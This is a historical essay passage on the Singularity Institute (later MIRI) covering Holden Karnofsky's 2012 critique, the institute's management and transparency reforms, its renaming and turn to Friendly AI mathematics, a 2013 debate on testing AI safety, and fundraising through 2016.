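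Nick Beckstead replied in 2010 that someone who cannot name a probability can still be confident that it exceeds some minimum. He compared donating to voting in an American swing state, where the chance of deciding a presidential election can be about one in 10 million. An effort with the same chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would reduce it by one in a billion on average. With seven billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about seven lives, without counting future generations. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve more, though he could not show this. The argument works only for someone who accepts such a minimum, and Karnofsky could not comfortably set one for the institute's chance of success.

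The institute's leaders also rejected the mugging argument. "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't," the staff said in the 2011 interview. Muehlhauser held that the probability of a large impact was not tiny. The dispute with Karnofsky was therefore about how likely the institute was to succeed, and the size of the stakes could not settle it.

Karnofsky was interested in existential risk as a cause, but he did not think donors should support an organisation just because nobody else was working on it. Like multifoliaterose in 2010, he recommended a donor-advised fund. Donors could put "existential risk" in its name to show that the money was waiting for a good recipient, which would give the institute a reason to improve and new groups a reason to form. He thought this incentive alone made withholding better for the institute's mission than giving, although he did not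 want to cut off all its money.

Muehlhauser asked which charity would run such a fund and warned that the charity would have no legal duty to follow the donor's wishes. Karnofsky answered that it was simple to open an account with Vanguard, Schwab or Fidelity, and that he doubted any of them would refuse a grant to a group like the institute. After looking into it, Muehlhauser agreed that these providers were unlikely to overrule their clients.

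He also thought the institute would be easier to reform than to replace, because it already had donors, staff and experience with an unusually difficult cause, and reform cost money. Yudkowsky went further, saying that the recent improvements could not have happened on the budgets of earlier years. Muehlhauser himself publicly disagreed, because many of the improvements had cost very little. His answer helps Karnofsky's case, since an institute that can improve cheaply can respond to pressure from donors without first receiving more money from them. But the case for withholding donations also depends on a better use for the money eventually turning up. Wei Dai asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would meet his standard and to estimate the chance of one appearing within five or ten years if donors took his advice.

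### Which charities to compare

After reading both replies, Karnofsky accepted that some of his criticisms were weaker if the institute's mission was to reduce AI risk by whatever means worked. But he thought such a broad mission required stronger proof of competence. Donors can check the output of a group that sets out only to develop a theory of safe goals and compare it with others doing the same, but they have to rely much more on the general quality of the staff when a group may do anything that seems useful. Muehlhauser had offered the Sequences, the Summit and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction as achievements. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not find them sufficient proof.

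Karnofsky and the institute's defenders also disagreed about which charities to compare it with. As Karnofsky understood the replies, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky thought it enough to show that AI risk was overwhelmingly important and that the institute compared well with other groups working on it. Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for donations, and he did not accept that reducing existential risk should dominate other ways of helping humanity. A donor who shared his view could agree with much of what Muehlhauser wrote and still give to a malaria charity. Muehlhauser agreed that some of their differences came from deeply different worldviews.

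LessWrong's readers received the critique warmly. Their votes eventually gave it more than 320 points, compared with about 150 for Yudkowsky's reply and 70 for Muehlhauser's. Readers can vote for a post because it is well written as well as because they agree with it, and several praised Karnofsky's tone. The discussion grew so large that one reader, in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, proposed a separate thread for each objection.

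Another user asked how many people agreed with Karnofsky, and why the institute seemed intent on presenting its arguments better when it might need to check whether they were true. Few who answered said the critique had changed where they donated. One already preferred malaria charities. A supporter of the institute found the analysis largely sound but still valued the institute's work in publicising the danger. Someone else objected to the survey, arguing that most readers, including the person asking, knew too little for their opinions to be worth counting.

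## New management, the change of name and appeals for money to 2015

The institute had begun to reform before Karnofsky published his critique, and even before XiXiDu's questions of August 2010. It hired Amy Willey in December 2009, the month Vassar told supporters about the theft. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser credited her with building a "real" board, which began to meet monthly in February 2010. Willey also tracked what the Summit cost, helped cancel programs that achieved little for their cost, and started compiling monthly financial reports in December 2010. This gave the board better control of the money, but donors still had little financial information.

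Most of the management changed in the second half of 2011. Murray left at the end of the summer for a business opportunity. In September the institute hired Louie Helm as director of development and Muehlhauser and Shulman as researchers. Vassar, who was starting a personalised medicine company, kept the title of president but gave up his salary at his own suggestion. In November Muehlhauser became executive director, seven months after arriving as an intern and with no management experience.

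Within hours Muehlhauser asked LessWrong's users for questions. One asked whether promoting an intern so quickly would look bad. He answered "Not really" in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, saying that the institute put people where they were most useful, however recently they had joined. He said his first large project as an intern had been to spend over a hundred hours with his colleagues writing the institute's first strategic plan.

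Another user asked about the institute's lack of rigour. In March 2011 Muehlhauser had urged it to publish in mainstream journals, but he changed his mind a month later, after moving to the Bay Area. He argued that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts than read journal articles, that most of the work on an article comes after the main ideas are on paper, and that publication takes between four months and two years. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers still needed someone to write them up. These arguments are reasonable for a group in a hurry, but acting on them left outsiders with no independent review of the institute's research. By May 2012 Muehlhauser was listing peer-reviewed publications among the institute's improvements, and he expected more that year than in all previous years combined.

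### The arrogance problem and the new controls

In January 2012 Muehlhauser wrote on LessWrong that the institute had an arrogance problem, and asked for the worst examples. He had been trying to convey how much people could improve themselves, but some readers thought he was boasting. A friend had told him that listing one's powers doesn't impress anyone.

Many who replied thought the problem was a lack of results. One user's main suggestion was to produce more formal mathematics. Another, citing the claim about 30 to 40 papers, complained that the institute had been announcing such advances for years without publishing them. Somebody else thought it self-serving for a charity to call itself the best possible use of a donation, even if it was right. Muehlhauser pointed to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's early work on Friendly AI and his Harry Potter fan fiction. A reader then said that an ordinary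 person would see these as some esoteric blog posts, an eleven-year-old document that its own author considered out of date, and a rewritten children's book.

Muehlhauser made faster progress with administration. When Karnofsky's critique appeared, he answered the same day with a long comparison between the institute before September 2011 and the institute in May 2012. These are some of the changes he listed:

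| Area | Before September 2011 | May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | No strategic plan | A plan with the board's approval |
| Reporting | Very little news of the institute's work | Monthly progress reports and three rounds of questions and answers |
| Donors | No working database | A comprehensive database |
| Bank accounts | Too little monitoring to catch the theft early | Fewer accounts, with three or four people checking them |
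| Bookkeeping | Staff ignored the accountant's recommendations | Staff were adopting standard practice and looking for a bookkeeper |
| Project costs | Almost no tracking | Detailed tracking of major projects where possible |
| Introduction to AI risk | The Sequences, at over a million words, or an academic chapter | *Facing the Singularity*, in plain language |

Muehlhauser said the list showed an organisation "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". In July he added in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that the treasurer also checked the accounts and was neither an employee nor a board member. The treasurer's independence mattered because the people who stole the money in 2009 had worked for the institute.

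Several of the changes correspond to earlier complaints. Reinhart had asked whether a plan existed, multifoliaterose had asked for openness, and XiXiDu had wanted the institute's case in one place. In his critique, Karnofsky called the plan and the monthly reports improvements in transparency, but he could not find a clear measure by which the institute had agreed to be judged. Its goals were either very basic, such as designing a new website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers. He had a good impression of the new executive director and development director, but thought it reasonable to judge the institute on its record because both were so new.

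The institute also set limits on its openness. Wei Dai suggested publishing the minutes of board meetings so that outsiders could find errors in its strategy and donors could see the reasoning behind its decisions. Shulman objected that frank remarks about possible speakers or employees would hurt people. Muehlhauser did not want to spend time justifying every decision, and most of the reasoning took place outside board meetings anyway. He preferred to publish the plan, the tax returns and regular reports, and said he was starting "from pretty close to 0 on transparency".

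### Why it had taken so long

Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, started an unusually frank public argument with Muehlhauser, its director, by claiming that these improvements had depended on larger budgets. Muehlhauser answered that listing the institute's research problems had taken him 16 hours, and that several new websites and bibliographies had taken 10 to 25 hours each. Yudkowsky replied that the money had paid for Willey, Helm and Muehlhauser, for a new organisation to teach rationality, and for "trying things until something worked".

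Muehlhauser was not satisfied. His own method had been to read what experts advised, ask people who had already solved the problem, and do what they said. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. The donor database, the strategic plan and the monitoring of funds were all steps in a beginner's guide he called *Nonprofits for Dummies*. "Money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things," he wrote. He blamed a gap in general rationality, which the institute itself taught. He also admitted that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate.

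Yudkowsky then explained that he had not meant to blame a lack of money. He had known he could not run the organisation, and the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Donations had kept it going long enough to take risks, such as paying Muehlhauser to stay before anyone knew he would become director. After a further conversation, Muehlhauser had a higher opinion of Yudkowsky's judgment, because some mistakes that had looked obvious now seemed harder to foresee.

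The two accounts are compatible. The reforms cost little once somebody had decided to make them, but the institute paid for years of searching before it found that person. A donor who gave in 2009 was funding that search, perhaps without knowing it. Yudkowsky's account also shows a risk in Karnofsky's advice to withhold donations, because without reserves the institute might have closed before it found a competent manager.

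Other people with experience of charities found the delay ordinary. Gerard (2012), in *You need to read Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, wrote that most groups trying to improve the world are incompetent and fail, and that failing charities tend to linger and burn out good people. He had watched the Wikimedia Foundation, its British counterpart and an Australian music association take years over steps that seemed obvious afterwards. Yudkowsky told him that he had read *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies* in 2000, when he was founding the institute, so the advice alone had not been enough. Gerard concluded that the institute had lacked somebody with Muehlhauser's drive.

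A commenter with inside knowledge of the institute said that staff had tried several times before 2011 to write a strategy document, spending between 400 and 1,800 hours in total, and had given up each time because it was too far from finished. The commenter also said that the Visiting Fellows program existed largely to find people who could take over jobs, including management. A former volunteer doubted this, saying that the program had awarded fellows points for popular LessWrong posts and conference papers but none for improving the organisation. When the volunteer offered to help run the institute, they were told that someone so competent should start another business.

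One reader's main concern was that an institute that had ignored basic books on management might also be ignoring the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Someone replied that the two probably had little to do with each other. Another commenter pointed out that original technical work is far harder than good accounting, and that no beginner's guide teaches it. A donor could therefore be satisfied with everything on Muehlhauser's list and still not know whether the institute would make progress on Friendly AI.

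### A new name and a narrower purpose

Until 2012 the institute ran a conference, supported a forum and taught rationality as well as studying AI. Karnofsky had complained that these activities had little to do with its stated goal. The first step towards separating them came before his critique, when the 2011 strategic plan proposed moving most of the rationality work to a new organisation, which became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Muehlhauser had explained that the split would let people who cared about only one of the two causes support it independently.

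At the end of 2012 the institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation that ran courses on new technology. In a newsletter that Helm posted, Muehlhauser called this the biggest shift in the institute's operations since the Summit began in 2006. As part of the deal the institute agreed to change its name, which was similar to the buyer's, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A year later Yudkowsky gave Karnofsky another reason for the change, which was that the word "singularity" had become "overloaded", meaning that people used it for too many different things.

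Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute's turn from public outreach to the mathematics of Friendly AI to the same year. Muehlhauser gave his reasons in October 2013, when Karnofsky invited him and Yudkowsky to defend their strategy (transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2014). Muehlhauser thought that nobody else would start the technical work. He also expected it to answer some strategic questions that nobody could settle by reflection, such as how much harder it is to build a Friendly AI than any other AGI. Technical problems attracted more able people than strategy did, and academics took them more seriously. By then, CFAR, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism were doing much of what the institute had once done itself.

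The institute held workshops where mathematicians worked on open problems. One in November 2012 had led to a result by Paul Christiano on how a logical system can assign probabilities to statements about itself, and he was preparing it for a journal. Donors now had results that specialists could check. The new focus also removed most of the mismatch between the institute's goals and its activities, but it made Karnofsky's other objection more pressing, because the mathematics had to be relevant to the AI that people would eventually build.

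### Would the mathematics matter?

Karnofsky had brought two critics, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, to the meeting. Karnofsky's own questions were whether the institute should aim to build a Friendly AI itself or produce research for everyone, whether its work on technical problems would be useful in either case, and whether it was attracting the right people.

Yudkowsky had little hope of handing safety results to a future AI project that was about to destroy the world. He thought the builders would need to work with great caution from the beginning, because he knew of no technique that would turn an arbitrary powerful system into a Friendly one. Steinhardt thought that developers who planned for safety from the start would need less technical research, but somebody would first have to persuade them to do so, whereas more research would let them add safety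 later. He also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

Amodei asked Yudkowsky to suppose that within 10 or 20 years Google built a general vision system by statistical learning, and that nobody understood exactly what happened inside it. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put that system into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to, provided that the learning algorithm was well understood and the component only formed beliefs about the world. He worried about components that choose actions, and most of all about those that change the AI's own code, because one error there could permanently alter the AI's purpose. He was much more pessimistic about trying to impose a safe design on a finished system.

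They also disagreed about testing. Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky was asking for formal proofs where statistical evidence might do. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted statistical guarantees within the conditions they cover. After 1,000 independent draws from the same barrel without a failure, he would trust the next draw from it too. But he argued that once an AI has become far more intelligent, or has moved from a simulation into the real world, the draws no longer come from the same barrel.

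Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers combine tests, proofs about parts of the system and spare hardware. Steinhardt answered that a Mars rover is a poor model because its surroundings are so simple. "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff," he said. Yudkowsky's point about the barrel is sound, but a change of circumstances can also undermine a proof, which holds only while its assumptions do.

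In January 2014 the institute's leaders asked Karnofsky about his own priorities. Open Philanthropy's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014) shows that he was already interested in catastrophes, which were the subject of about half of GiveWell Labs' short investigations of possible causes. But he did not think it important to distinguish disasters that would kill everyone from other disasters of unprecedented size. He thought rapid progress had begun only with the Industrial Revolution, for reasons nobody fully understood, and that a large enough shock might end it permanently.

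Yudkowsky objected that an event with a 90% chance of destroying humanity's future is ninety times as bad as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought the probabilities were too speculative for it to be much use. Yudkowsky then suggested that the real difference was that people who worried most about existential risk expected the decisive event to be something not yet happening, such as an AI improving itself, while Karnofsky saw the future more as a continuation of present trends. Karnofsky's view would lead a funder to spread its attention over climate change, engineered diseases and much else, whereas Yudkowsky's would give a donor far more reason to pay for research on a machine that does not yet exist.

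### Appeals for money

The institute often raised money through matching challenges, in which large donors promised to match other people's gifts up to a limit. The challenge that Kaj announced in late 2010 had a limit of $125,000, as did another in the summer of 2011. Muehlhauser estimated that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story brought in a quarter or a fifth of the money from the second. If that is right, the fiction that critics saw as a distraction was also helping to fund the institute's other work. A match adds to a charity's income only if the large donor would otherwise have given less, and the total raised cannot show whether that was so.

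The next appeal, for $100,000 at the end of 2011, started slowly. Helm (2011), in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, wrote that 2011 had been the institute's biggest year yet. He argued that academics and the US military had begun to study the ethics of machines but only for limited applications, whereas the institute had worked on smarter-than-human AI for longer than anybody. Helm also looked for help that cost donors nothing, and in late 2011 he opened an account with Google, which gave charities $10,000 of free advertising a month. He and a colleague spent several months making adjustments before they could use the full amount.

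Donors had good reason to ask what extra money would buy, since the staff had told Karnofsky in a February 2011 interview that they had no immediate plans for it. A member of the institute later said that Murray's answers in the interview had represented its position badly. XiXiDu asked the new director, Muehlhauser, what he would do with $10 million or $100 million. For the larger sum, his best guess was that the institute would argue its case in person to the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and philosophers, then pay those it convinced to work together in one building. He gave no estimate of how many would accept.

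His proposals of July 2012 were more modest. They included an online encyclopedia of AI risk written by dozens of part-time researchers, new ways to reach young mathematicians, and a document in which Yudkowsky would set out the open problems in Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had still not done this in October 2013, when he told Karnofsky that he needed to describe the problems as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook first.

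On May 6, 2014, the institute took part in Silicon Valley Gives, a one-day appeal by local charities. In 2015 Nate Soares succeeded Muehlhauser, who left to work for GiveWell. According to Timelines Wiki, Soares continued in the direction set under Muehlhauser and coordinated more with other AI safety groups. That summer's fundraiser had a first target of $250,000 and raised about $630,000, more than the institute spent in all of 2009.

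In September 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had changed his mind about several issues, including the importance of risks from advanced AI. The same year Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell Labs, made its first grant to the institute, of $500,000. After its technical advisers reviewed the institute's recent papers with help from outside academics, Open Philanthropy reported strong reservations about the research. It thought progress had been limited and that other lines of work were more likely to reduce the danger. It still made the grant, partly because the institute had helped draw attention to the problem.
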